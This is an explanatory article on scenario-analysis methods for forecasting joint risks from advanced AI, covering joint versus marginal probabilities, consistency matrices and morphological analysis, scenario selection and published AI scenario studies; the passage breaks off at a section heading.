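# Scenario analysis methods for forecasting joint risks from advanced AI

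## Scenarios, forecasts and the problem of joint uncertainty

Scenario analysis is a family of methods for describing several ways the future could unfold and working out what each would mean for decisions today. Military planners, oil companies and climate researchers have used it since the middle of the twentieth century, and researchers have recently applied it to advanced artificial intelligence. Many of the gravest AI risks are joint risks, meaning harms that depend on several uncertain things going badly together. For example, a very capable system that never leaves the laboratory poses a different danger from one that runs banks and power grids in a country where no authority can inspect it. Separate estimates of capability, deployment and regulation do not give the probability of the second situation.

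### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a course of events, or a state of the world, that someone presents as possible, though it need not be likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability, and later events can show how good it was.

People easily confuse scenarios with forecasts, especially when a scenario includes dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative that follows AI from the systems of its day to ones that improve themselves, explains in a footnote that the story shows "something like our mode", the single most probable course. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) was somewhat later, so a reader who takes the story's date for their median credits them with a shorter timeline than they held. Other scenario writers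 do not aim to show the most probable course. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* for diversity and their power to provoke thought as well as for plausibility. The scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

A scenario must settle several uncertain features of the future, called factors, such as the speed of AI progress. Each factor has a set of possible values, called states, such as slow, steady or very fast. A configuration is one choice of state for every factor. With three speeds of progress, narrow or broad deployment, and weak or strong governance, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 configurations, one of which is very fast progress, broad deployment and weak governance. A writer turns a configuration into a scenario by adding actors, dates and causes. In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research group that works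 on AI risk, proposed to generate AI scenarios in this way. The group would collect published scenarios, identify the factors on which they differ, which it calls "key parameters", and combine them in new ways.

### Where the methods come from

The narrative tradition goes back to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the American policy research organisation RAND. In the late 1940s, according to the business magazine strategy+business, he began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. At the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, two planners named Newland and Alkema had sent senior executives their first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971, according to the Harvard Business Review (2013). Pierre Wack, who joined them at about that time, became the method's best-known advocate. In 1985 he argued that hiring more or better forecasters would not solve the planner's problem, since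 "No single 'right' projection can be deduced from past behavior." The combinatorial tradition began with the Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky. His morphological analysis lists the factors of a problem and their states, forms every configuration and discards those that contain contradictions. So many techniques followed that *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another author's description of the field as "methodological chaos".

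Most practitioners encountered only one of these techniques. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) traces the two-axis chart to Wack and calls it the default for scenario work, although it is one of more than two dozen. The planner picks the two uncertainties that seem to matter most, makes them the axes of a chart, and writes a story for each of the four quadrants. Four stories are easy to remember and discuss in a meeting, which probably explains much of the chart's success.

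For joint risks the chart has a serious defect, because it either omits every factor beyond the chosen two or includes it unexamined. Suppose the axes are speed of progress and strength of governance. Whoever writes the "very fast, weak" quadrant will probably also assume broad deployment, and so leave out the case where very fast progress stays hidden inside a single laboratory. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some researchers worry about this case in particular, since outsiders would see little of the gains until the developer decided to deploy. Methods that follow Zwicky keep all the factors, but ten factors with three states each make 59,049 configurations. Nobody can write that many stories, so these methods need a rule for discarding configurations. The simplest is a consistency matrix, a table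 of which pairs of states can occur together.

### Three probabilities and the range they leave open

The marginal probability of a state is its probability whatever the states of the other factors. The joint probability of several states is the probability that they all hold at once. Suppose a panel of experts gives very fast AI progress a marginal probability of 0.5, broad deployment 0.5 and weak governance 0.4. How probable is it that all three hold?

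The usual shortcut is to multiply the three probabilities, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10. This is correct if the three factors are independent, meaning that learning the state of one or two would not change the odds on the rest, but the panel never said they were. One can place the three states among 100 equally likely futures, numbered 1 to 100, with very fast progress in 50, broad deployment in 50 and weak governance in 40.

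| Arrangement | Very fast progress | Broad deployment | Weak governance | Futures with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and deployment never coincide | 1–50 | 51–100 | 1–40 | 0 |
| Independent | 1–50 | 26–75 | 16–35 and 66–85 | 10 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 1–50 | 1–50 | 1–40 | 40 |

All three rows match the panel's figures exactly, as does any joint probability from 0 to 0.4.

The ceiling is the smallest of the marginals, because a combination cannot happen more often than its rarest part. The floor for three states is the sum of the marginals minus 2, or zero if that is negative. Here the marginals sum to 1.4, so the floor is zero. The range is narrow only when the marginals are near 0 or 1. If the panel had given each state 0.9, the floor would have been 0.7 and the ceiling 0.9, so the product, 0.73, could not have been far wrong. Forecasts about advanced AI tend to fall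 in the middle, where the range is widest.

Asking the panel about pairs of factors can still leave a wide range for the probability of all three together. Three factors with two states each make eight configurations, and because their probabilities sum to 1, seven numbers determine them all. The panel has supplied three, one for each factor. Suppose it adds the three pairwise probabilities, and they match what independence would imply: 0.25 for fast progress with broad deployment and 0.2 for each of the other two pairs. The probability of all three together can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

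This gap carries over to estimates of harm. If the full combination brought a 1 in 20 chance of a catastrophic accident, it would contribute 0.5 percentage points of risk under independence, 2 points at the ceiling, and none at the floor. Refining the three original forecasts would not help decide between these figures.

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Asking experts for a joint probability presupposes some agreement about how the factors affect each other. Planners call situations without such agreement deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as existing when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the outcomes. All three conditions hold for AI. Researchers disagree about the model, including whether rapid gains inside laboratories would spread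 quickly into the economy. On probabilities, Convergence Analysis cites a forecasting tournament, with results published in July 2023, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions) still disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI after months of debate. On values, a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation quite differently.

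Sarma and colleagues, whose report RAND published in April 2026, conclude that planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of treating them as point estimates to optimise around. They draw on defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, or for an attack like that of 11 September 2001, without waiting for everyone to agree how probable it is. These officials select contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those for which preparation is lacking, and work out responses. In their view, AGI forecasts are useful for deciding which futures to plan for and which observations should prompt a change of plan. For example, planners would have to revisit any assumption of long timelines if AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI automated more than half of AI research.

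Sarma and colleagues are less opposed to numbers than their slogan suggests. They rate trends in computing power as a robust signal and predictions of specific years as a weak one, and they want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different policy. They observe that an official told only that some event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether any action would change that chance.

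The report also discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of its text, while the researchers set the direction, reviewed the drafts and checked the facts. They found and corrected false citations and overstated claims. Since the report synthesises published work and presents no new data, its case for scenario planning rests on argument, chiefly the analogy with defence planning. That analogy is imperfect because defence planners know roughly what a naval blockade looks like and have seen wars begin, whereas planners for AGI disagree about what the world will look like after it arrives.

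Forecasters object that scenarios without probabilities cannot be used to rank risks. The same dispute has arisen in climate policy. According to *Deep Uncertainty*, part of the university course notes for CEVE 421/521, the climatologist Stephen Schneider held that the UN's climate panel caused confusion by not assigning probabilities to its emissions scenarios, and that this let people who wanted to highlight extreme outcomes misuse them. He wanted analysts to attempt probabilities at each step of the modelling chain, however uncertain. Robert Lempert, a leading figure in robust decision making, replied that analysis which begins by predicting the future is inadequate under such deep uncertainty. Robust decision making tests policies across many futures and looks for those that hold up in most of them.

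A small calculation supports Schneider's side. Suppose a planner can fund preparation for only one of two dangers. The first has a probability of 0.2 and would do 100 units of harm, an expected loss of 20. The second is the fast, broad and weakly governed world, which would do 200 units of harm. Its joint probability lies between 0 and 0.4, so its expected loss lies between 0 and 80. If the factors are independent, the probability is 0.10 and the expected loss is 20, the same as for the first danger. The planner's choice therefore depends entirely on how the factors depend on one another. Calling both dangers "plausible and consequential" does not help the planner choose, and "plausible" is already a rough probability judgement without a number. Sarma and colleagues concede a related weakness, that the argument that preparing too much does less harm than preparing too little will, if pushed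 far enough, justify almost any precautionary spending.

How much this matters depends on the decision. An agency doesn't need a probability to test whether its incident-reporting system would survive a year of very fast progress, but it needs at least a rough one to decide which of two programmes to fund and which to drop. In the example, a confident judgement that the joint probability is above 0.10 would be enough, and experts who would never agree on an exact figure might agree on that.

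### Why AI is a hard case

Insurers can estimate joint losses from records of past storms and floods, but there is no such record for AGI because it has not arrived. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI, in a study cited by Sarma and colleagues, and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy tried to build a base rate with Laplace's rule of succession, which in its simplest form gives the next trial a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures. If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a trial, the chance for the next year after 70 failures is 1 in 72, or about 1.4 percent. The result depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson allowed for the rapid growth of computation in AI research, his central estimates moved from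 the middle of the century to as early as the 2030s. These estimates cover only one factor, the arrival of AGI, and there are no past trials from which to estimate the chance of very fast progress combined with broad deployment and weak governance.

Forecasts are also hard to combine when they define outcomes differently. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the similar-sounding full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, people deploy it widely, and society changes measurably. Without this distinction, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 appears to contradict an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, but both may be right if progress is fast and diffusion is slow. Multiplying probabilities from different surveys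 risks combining outcomes that the respondents never had in mind together.

The factors also affect one another, and people disagree about the sign of the effect. Those who expect gradual progress generally think that capability and deployment will advance together, while those who expect a sudden jump think one could advance without the other. Governance is harder still to forecast because it responds both to capability and to beliefs about capability. Several AI companies have written safety rules that tighten when a model shows specific dangerous abilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants played out the US government's response to AGI. Those who believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage urged a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal processes. On the other hand,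 Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any single milestone changing policy dramatically.

Under the panel's figures, very fast progress and broad deployment could coincide in 40 of the 100 futures. Weak governance might accompany 30 of those 40 if governments cannot keep up, but only 4 if visible danger frightens them into acting. The probability of all three occurring together is 0.30 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, though the panel's marginal forecast for weak governance is 0.4 in both.

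## How a consistency matrix works

An analyst may be able to rule out a combination of states without being able to estimate its probability. Morphological analysis, which Zwicky developed at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s, relies on such judgements. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) illustrates its uses with some 80 published articles, on subjects from engineering design to policy analysis and creative writing. Tom Ritchey, a former research director at the Swedish National Defence Research Agency, has written much of the modern guidance. In his version, a working group judges whether each pair of states from different factors can coexist and records its verdicts in the consistency matrix. He calls this step cross-consistency assessment.

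### A case with three factors

A simple example has three factors with three states each. AI progress can plateau, continue steadily or become self-accelerating, with AI systems doing enough of the research to speed up their own improvement. Developers can restrict their best models to a few users, deploy them broadly but keep them closed, or release them with open weights, so that anyone can run and alter them. Governance can be absent, national, or international and binding.

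The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of states. If the factors have n₁, n₂, … nₖ states, then

configurations = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

which here gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The number of cells in the matrix, one for each pair that the group has to judge, is

cells = ½ [(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)² − (n₁² + n₂² + … + nₖ²)]

The squared sum counts the cells of a square table that pairs every state with every state. The subtraction removes the blocks that pair a factor with itself, since progress cannot be both steady and at a plateau. Halving removes duplicates, because the table lists each remaining pair, such as a plateau and a treaty, twice. Here the result is ½ (81 − 27) = 27 pairs.

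The number of cells equals the number of configurations here only because the case is so small. The ten three-state factors make 59,049 configurations, too many for anyone to write up, but need only 405 cells. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives the figures for factors with four states. Three such factors make 64 configurations and 48 cells, while nine make 262,144 configurations and 576 cells. This gap makes the method practical. If two states contradict each other, every configuration that contains both is impossible, so a single judgement can rule out thousands of configurations without anyone examining them.

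Suppose the group forbids three pairs. It rules out a plateau with binding international governance, on the grounds that governments rarely accept binding limits on a technology that no longer alarms them. It rules out open weights with binding international governance because a treaty could not control models that anyone can copy. It rules out self-accelerating progress with open weights because no developer would give away a system that was improving itself. All three judgments are open to dispute. In the matrix, X marks a forbidden pair and a dash marks a permitted one.

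| | Restricted | Broad but closed | Open weights | No governance | National | Binding international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | – | – | – | – | – | X |
| Steady | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Self-accelerating | – | – | X | – | – | – |
| Restricted | | | | – | – | – |
| Broad but closed | | | | – | – | – |
| Open weights | | | | – | – | X |

Each forbidden pair removes three configurations, one for each state of the remaining factor. The three pairs together remove seven configurations rather than nine because two configurations each contain two forbidden pairs. Both combine open weights with a binding treaty, one with a plateau in progress and the other with self-accelerating progress, and each contains a second forbidden pair. The remaining twenty configurations fit into a small table that lists the kinds of governance still possible for each combination of progress and deployment.

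| | Restricted | Broad but closed | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | none, national | none, national | none, national |
| Steady | none, national, international | none, national, international | none, national |
| Self-accelerating | none, national, international | none, national, international | impossible |

An analyst can now fix any factor as the input and see which values of the others remain possible. If governance is fixed at binding international, progress must be steady or self-accelerating and deployment must be restricted or closed, which leaves four configurations. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, calls a matrix used this way an inference model.

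The three bans cover 11 percent of the cells and remove 26 percent of the configurations. The same share of bans removes far more when there are more factors, because a configuration of three factors contains only three pairs that could be banned, while one of ten factors contains 45. If one cell in nine were banned at random, only about 300 of the 59,049 configurations of ten three-state factors would remain. Actual bans remove fewer configurations because they overlap. In his bachelor's thesis, *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling*, Kempf (2015) planned a holiday for four friends with six factors such as duration, transport and cost. He banned 43 of 397 pairs, also 11 percent, which cut 16,200 configurations to 4,641. Random bans would have left about 2,900. Ritchey observes that when states form a scale, such as low to high, the bans tend to fall on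 pairs of opposite extremes.

Before judging the cells between two factors, the group should ask whether the factors constrain each other directly. Ritchey warns that beginners find incompatibilities everywhere because they count indirect connections as direct ones. For example, someone might argue that restricted deployment is incompatible with a plateau, since treaties are the main reason for restriction and a plateau rules treaties out. This connection is indirect because it depends on a third factor, governance, and the matrix already rules out treaties during a plateau. Ruling out restricted deployment during a plateau as well would delete the two configurations in which companies restrict their models for their own reasons.

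### Logical, empirical and normative contradictions

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for forbidding a pair. Logical contradictions follow from the meaning of the words. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters in the mid-1990s, a policy of building only in the largest cities was logically incompatible with giving everyone in the country the same quality of shelter. Empirical contradictions depend on knowledge of the world, including laws of nature, limited resources and the present state of technology. In a study for a disaster research centre in Kobe, the group marked earthquakes as incompatible with any strategy of preventing the hazard itself, because nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. Normative contradictions concern what people ought to do. Swedish fire chiefs told Ritchey's team that almost every rescue service could be given specialised equipment for chemical accidents, but that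 doing so without training the crews was bad policy.

In the AI example, the ban on open weights under a treaty is logical if the group defines the treaty as one that controls who may hold the most capable models. The other two bans are empirical because they rest on guesses about how governments and companies behave. Ritchey reports that logical contradictions usually make up only a small part of a matrix, so the matrix depends mostly on judgements that later events could overturn. He counts "highly improbable" pairs as empirical contradictions, and he qualifies the earthquake example with the word "yet". AI technology changes within months, so bans that depend on its current state need a date and a reason beside them.

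Normative bans make sense when the configurations are strategies, because an organisation can strike out the ones it would never adopt. When the configurations are futures, normative bans remove the events that people most want to avoid. For example, many readers would call self-accelerating progress without any governance unacceptable, but a group that banned the pair for that reason would delete two of the configurations that a risk study is meant to examine. Ritchey advises analysts to use normative constraints with care and to label them clearly. For studies of AI risk, it seems better to be stricter and leave them out until the group compares policies.

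### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

Zwicky worked by hand and rated each pair as either possible or impossible. Software became available in the mid-1990s, and Ritchey added the rating K for pairs that are possible but unlikely, far-fetched or problematic. The analyst can then view the surviving configurations with or without the K pairs. Ritchey resists finer scales because of what he calls false resolution, where the scores are more precise than the knowledge behind them.

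Other practitioners score every pair on a numerical scale and rank configurations by their average score. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) uses a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly inconsistent) to +3 (strongly consistent). In its example of an electricity company, one configuration combines new competitors from other industries, few customers switching supplier, and slow digitalisation. The three pairs score −3, −3 and +3, so the configuration averages −1 and ranks low. Seeve and Vilkkumaa object to yes-or-no verdicts because a single perceived inconsistency can rule out an otherwise interesting configuration.

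Averaging has the opposite weakness, since it can hide a contradiction. A configuration of ten factors has 45 pairs. If 44 of them score +1 and the last is a contradiction scored −3, the average is 0.91, only slightly below the 1.0 it would be if every pair scored +1. An impossible future could then rank above hundreds of coherent ones. Seeve and Vilkkumaa mention scoring contradictions at minus infinity, so that no number of good pairs can make up for them. The scores then exclude any configuration that contains a contradiction and rank the others. This is probably the best arrangement for AI, provided that the group keeps minus infinity for contradictions that follow from its own definitions.

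A graded scale also requires the analyst to choose a cut-off, and the choice can decide the result. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) built scenarios of human civilisation a thousand years from now to help astronomers think about which traces of technology they might detect on other planets. They used two matrices and scored pairs from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. The first matrix combined two kinds of economy, four kinds of political rule and two kinds of social organisation, which makes 16 configurations and 20 pairs. They kept pairs that scored 2 or 3, which discarded eight pairs and left three configurations. The second matrix covered technology and had 360 configurations and 113 pairs. They kept only pairs that scored 3, which discarded 50 pairs and left eleven configurations.

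The researchers say that a smaller set would make the later analysis less burdensome. That is a sensible practical concern, but it has no bearing on which futures are possible, and a pair with moderate consistency survived in one matrix and failed in the other. This has a large effect on the content. In the first matrix, every configuration with "rule by none" was eliminated, so none of the ten final scenarios has a world without organised global politics. Readers can check such a result only if they have the individual scores, which the paper prints.

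The same study used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to describe each pair in plain language and draft short arguments for and against its consistency. The researchers then reviewed the arguments and set the scores. They report that this saved significant time but that some of the model's assessments were wrong. This approach makes sense for a matrix of 113 cells, where people tire and begin to repeat themselves. However, the study had no comparison group that worked without the model, so it is unclear how much the drafts influenced the final scores.

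### Choosing a few that differ

Twenty configurations are too many to write up, and a larger matrix may leave thousands. Most groups therefore want three to five that are consistent and as different from one another as possible. *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (Tietje, 2005) develops three ways to pick them, including a measure of how much the scenarios in a set differ, and uses a large case study to show that the methods' selections agree.

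The simplest distance between two configurations is the number of factors on which they differ. In the AI example it is possible to choose three configurations that differ from each other on all three factors:

- plateau, open weights, national governance
- steady progress, broad but closed deployment, binding international governance
- self-accelerating progress, restricted deployment, no governance

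Every state appears exactly once, so the set is about as varied as possible. However, twelve sets of three do equally well by this measure, and only one of them contains self-accelerating progress with broad deployment and no governance, the combination closest to the joint risk that the panel's forecasts could not settle. Rules that reward difference do not favour dangerous combinations, so a group that relies on them may end up with a varied set that omits the future it was worried about.

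Seeve and Vilkkumaa also object to maximising distance because the chosen set may omit some states, including developments that participants thought important enough to list. They instead look for the smallest set in which every state appears at least once. When several sets qualify, they prefer the one whose least consistent member is as consistent as possible, since sceptical readers would attack the least believable scenario first. In their electricity example, they choose a set with an average consistency of 2.33 over one with 2.42 because the weakest configuration in the rejected set scores only 2.0.

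In 2017, a project group used their method to develop scenarios for 2030 for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization. The group chose ten factors with four states each, giving about a million configurations and 720 pairs of states. Consultants scored the pairs, and the organisation's representatives discussed the scores and revised some of them. A program then kept the 10,000 most consistent configurations. The optimisation could then have selected four that covered every state, but the client wanted five scenarios, some of them including states that might not appear in any of the most consistent configurations. The group therefore made the final choice by hand, using a map that placed similar configurations close together. This suggests that the calculation is more useful for discarding configurations than for choosing among those that remain, since the final choice depended on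 considerations that the consistency scores did not include.

Later researchers have tried to build some of those reasons into the selection. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, choose scenarios that differ from one another and also expose the weaknesses of a proposed policy, which would answer the objection about the eleven sets that omit the dangerous combination. Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario search*, optimise for comprehensiveness as well as diversity and plausibility. *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions* assumes that the uncertainties follow a joint bell curve, even when nobody can measure them, and takes scenarios along the curve's main directions of variation. This avoids most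 of the pairwise questions and needs relatively few numerical judgements, but a bell curve gives every combination some probability, so the method does not naturally rule out contradictory combinations.

### Three states that cannot hold together

A matrix of pairs cannot record a contradiction that arises only among three states. In Kempf's holiday example, a trip of one to two weeks can cost 250 to 500 euros, a weekend in an all-inclusive hotel can also cost that much, and a two-week stay in an all-inclusive hotel is possible. But the three states cannot all hold together, because nobody sells two all-inclusive weeks at that price.

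Self-accelerating progress, broad deployment and a binding treaty may also be compatible in pairs but not all together. Self-accelerating progress could coexist with a treaty if it took place in a few monitored laboratories. Broad deployment could coexist with a treaty if progress were slow enough for inspectors to examine each model before release. Self-accelerating progress could coexist with broad deployment if no inspections were required. With all three, inspectors would have to certify new models faster than they could test them, so either the treaty would fail or deployment would have to be restricted.

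If the group accepts this argument, it should delete one configuration and keep the other 19, but ruling out a pair of outcomes cannot do this. Ruling out the combination of self-accelerating progress and a treaty would also delete the monitored laboratories. Ruling out broad deployment and a treaty would also delete the slow, well-inspected world. Ruling out self-accelerating progress and broad deployment would delete both futures in which very fast progress spreads through the economy under weak rules or none. The group can only keep the impossible configuration or lose possible ones with it.

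The obvious remedy is to judge triples as well. Kempf tried this on the holiday example, where 1,958 triples remained after the pairwise stage. He judged only the 678 that came from sets of three factors that seemed likely to interact, all of them involving cost. He found 144 of these triples inconsistent, which reduced the 4,641 configurations to 1,786. This is a considerable reduction, but it took more effort than judging the pairs. Each judgement of a triple removed about four configurations on average, compared with about 29 for each pairwise judgement. Triples are also harder to judge, because the assessor has to imagine three things at once and no longer has a table in which neighbouring cells help to keep the judgements uniform.

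Kempf advises against checking every triple, then every set of four, and so on. In his example, 5,645 sets of four and 8,152 sets of five were left to check but only 4,641 complete configurations, so reading the configurations would have been quicker. Russell Rhyne, who developed the method after Zwicky, went straight from checking pairs to reading the remaining configurations. Kempf cites one of Rhyne's cases in which the pairwise stage cut 189,000 configurations to fewer than 100, which can be read in a day.

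Kempf also argues that well-chosen factors are independent, so contradictions among three or more states should be rare. This is less reassuring for AI, where the factors affect one another. A group could first ask, as he did, which trios of factors are likely to interact. With only three factors, it can simply read the 20 remaining combinations, but with ten it would have to consider 120 trios before judging any combination of three states.

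### Survival and likelihood

The share of surviving configurations that contain a given state depends on how finely the group divides the other states, so it can't be read as a probability. Binding international governance appears in four of the 20 surviving configurations, or 20 percent. If the group splits national governance into a light and a strict version, and both are compatible with everything that national governance was compatible with before, 28 configurations survive. The share with binding international governance then drops to 14 percent, although nobody has learned anything about treaties. Ritchey would undo this split, because he merges neighbouring states that receive the same verdicts throughout the matrix. Merging keeps the table tidy, but it gives no reason to think that the remaining states are equally probable.

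People who use consistency matrices generally say that they are not estimating how likely their scenarios are. Haqq-Misra and colleagues state that they did not assess the likelihood of theirs. Seeve and Vilkkumaa do not estimate probabilities when they rank configurations because they fear that doing so would pull the exercise towards business as usual. They argue that if participants explore unusual pairs with an open mind, the most consistent configurations may include some that would have seemed surprising at the start.

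Forbidding a pair of outcomes in the matrix amounts to claiming that their joint probability is zero, or close enough to zero to ignore. That claim can conflict with forecasts the same people have made elsewhere. If a panel gave self-accelerating progress a probability of 0.5 and open weights 0.6, the probability of both would have to be at least 0.1, so the panel could not consistently forbid the pair. Few groups check their bans against their forecasts, though it takes only a minute.

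The opposite error, forbidding too little, is also common. Ritchey writes that the pairwise stage typically removes 90 percent of configurations and sometimes 99. In his paper on cross-consistency assessment, however, he says that scenarios of the distant future often keep a large share of their configurations because nobody can confidently rule much out. The toy case, which keeps 74 percent, is an example. The technosphere study is unusual because it covered a period of a thousand years and still kept only 3 percent of its technology configurations. This is partly due to the strict cut-off, and the rest is due to confident judgments made without evidence about that period.

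The exception probably applies fully to transformative AI. There is little precedent to show that two states exclude each other, so a cautious group will rule out few pairs and be left with a long list of configurations, while a bold group will get a short list that depends on claims it cannot support. Keeping an impossible configuration wastes an afternoon, but if a group drops a possible and dangerous one, that configuration may never come up again. Groups that study risk therefore have reason to keep doubtful pairs, mark them, and rely on the selection stage to shorten the list.

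### Verdicts and definitions

Most disputes over a cell turn out to be about what a state means. The group forbade open weights under binding international governance because it pictured a treaty that controls who may hold the most capable models. If the treaty only required governments to report accidents to each other, publishing weights would not breach it, and 21 configurations would survive instead of 20. The ban on combining a plateau with a treaty depends even more on the definition. The group assumed that governments would see no need for a treaty once progress had stopped. But if the treaty limits the computing power that developers may use, it could cause the plateau, and the group should expect to see the two together. Removing that ban leaves 22 configurations.

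Ritchey regards this sensitivity as a benefit. He calls the assessment a "garbage detector" because vague concepts fail when someone has to judge whether they are compatible with others. His groups routinely rename, split or redefine their factors after a first attempt at the matrix, and he counts that attempt as part of designing the factors. If participants want to answer "it depends", the state is too broad and needs splitting. If a state is incompatible with every state of some other factor, his software requires the group to add an option such as "not relevant" to that factor. Otherwise the state would disappear from all configurations without anyone having decided to drop it.

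He also insists on an outside facilitator with no stake in the problem, and on a written reason for every judgment that is not obvious. Anyone who presents the result should be able to explain why a forbidden pair is impossible and give an example of a strange-looking permitted pair. These precautions take time, so published studies often print the matrix without the reasons. They matter because two groups that define the same words differently can produce different lists of surviving combinations, and a reader who sees only the lists will mistake the difference for a disagreement about the future.

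### Time

A configuration describes an end state but not how the world got there. One configuration that survives in the example combines self-accelerating progress, restricted deployment and a binding treaty. Governments may have signed the treaty while progress was steady, before a monitored laboratory began to automate its research. Or the acceleration may have come first and frightened governments into signing. In that case there was a period of very fast progress without a treaty, and much of the danger may lie in that period. Both histories end in the same configuration, so the matrix cannot distinguish them. A verdict also doesn't record which state influences the other, but other methods do.

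Ignoring time can make the verdicts wrong. The group ruled out self-accelerating progress with open weights because it assumed no developer would publish a system that was improving itself. But a developer might publish a model while progress was steady, and nobody can withdraw published weights. If someone later used that model to start the acceleration, the forbidden pair would occur even though no developer had published a self-improving system.

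*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) criticizes morphological analysis mainly for lacking a sequence of events. Its program instead starts from a present situation. The analyst specifies the actors, the events that can occur, the conditions each event requires, and a budget, the maximum number of events in a story. The program finds every outcome that a permitted series of events can reach within the budget and returns one scenario for each. Outcomes count as different when they differ on the factors the analyst cares about. The scenarios are therefore diverse by definition, and the program does not rank them by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar futures.

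Rules can apply to the whole course of a story. In a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, a united cartel can impose an embargo and can also split. Each event is possible when it happens, but together they leave a divided cartel enforcing an embargo, which makes no sense. The program excludes this story with a rule that an embargo requires a united cartel at every moment. A consistency matrix could forbid the same pair, but only in the end state, so it would not exclude a story in which the contradiction arose and was resolved earlier.

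Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on past events. Given six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and a budget of five events, it returned eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the following five years, and each is the final event in one of the scenarios. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three about once in 45 tries. The result is less impressive than those odds suggest, because the researchers wrote the rules years after the starting date, when the wars were common knowledge, and it is easier to think of a rule that allows a particular war once that war has happened. A companion test on the Suez Canal found the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from December 2023, but missed the production stops of January 2024. The approach also requires more from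 the analyst than a matrix does, since someone has to specify what each event requires and what it changes, and experts disagree about both for a subject such as self-accelerating AI.

An analyst who prefers to keep the matrix can add time by treating each period as a separate set of factors. Progress, deployment and governance in 2028 and again in 2032 make six factors, 729 configurations and 135 cells. The group can then forbid transitions as well as combinations, such as open weights in 2028 followed by restricted access to the same models in 2032. It must make five times as many judgments as for a single period, and 81 of the 135 are about whether one state can follow another after four years of AI development.

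## Consistency analysis applied to AI futures

Three groups have used morphological analysis to write scenarios of advanced AI and have published enough detail for a reader to redo the arithmetic. A team from an American intelligence university went from more than 15 million configurations to four scenarios, a European think tank from 512 to five, and a British government office from 32 to five. In each case, choices people made outside the consistency matrix shaped the final set at least as much as the judgments within it. The American team seems not to have judged the consistency of any pair of values.

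### Expert ratings in place of verdicts

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) describes the future of AI with 14 factors, each with three or four states. Six concern the technology, including its capability, its timeline, how widely it spreads and the speed of "takeoff" to far more powerful systems. Three concern competition between developers and the main dangers. Five concern control, such as who builds the first advanced system, in which region, and how strong international governance is. The paper gives the number of states as 47, but its printed ratings cover 46, and only 46 fits its total of 15,116,544 configurations (four factors with four states and ten with three, or 4⁴ × 3¹⁰). A full consistency matrix for these factors has 981 cells.

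The researchers surveyed people about each state on its own and did not ask anyone to judge those cells. Respondents rated each state's likelihood and its impact on society and security. The researchers recruited from AI companies including OpenAI and DeepMind, from universities, from defence and intelligence, and from forums on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. Respondents found the impact questions harder because those questions required more speculation. Ratings from newcomers to the field varied widely, while those from experienced respondents were closer to the average.

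The highest impact ratings went to a fast takeoff (0.88), an arms race (0.86) and AI systems that seek influence (0.84). The states rated most likely were that a developer in the US or Europe would develop advanced AI first (0.78) and that the main dangers would be failures of AI systems and goals that do not match what people intended (0.74 each). These ratings are a useful record of opinion in 2022; the newest milestones the study mentions are Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gato. But they contain no information about pairs of states, because the researchers told respondents to rate every state independently. The researchers left the connections between states for a later step, but that step used only the same separate ratings.

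### What averaging does to a pair

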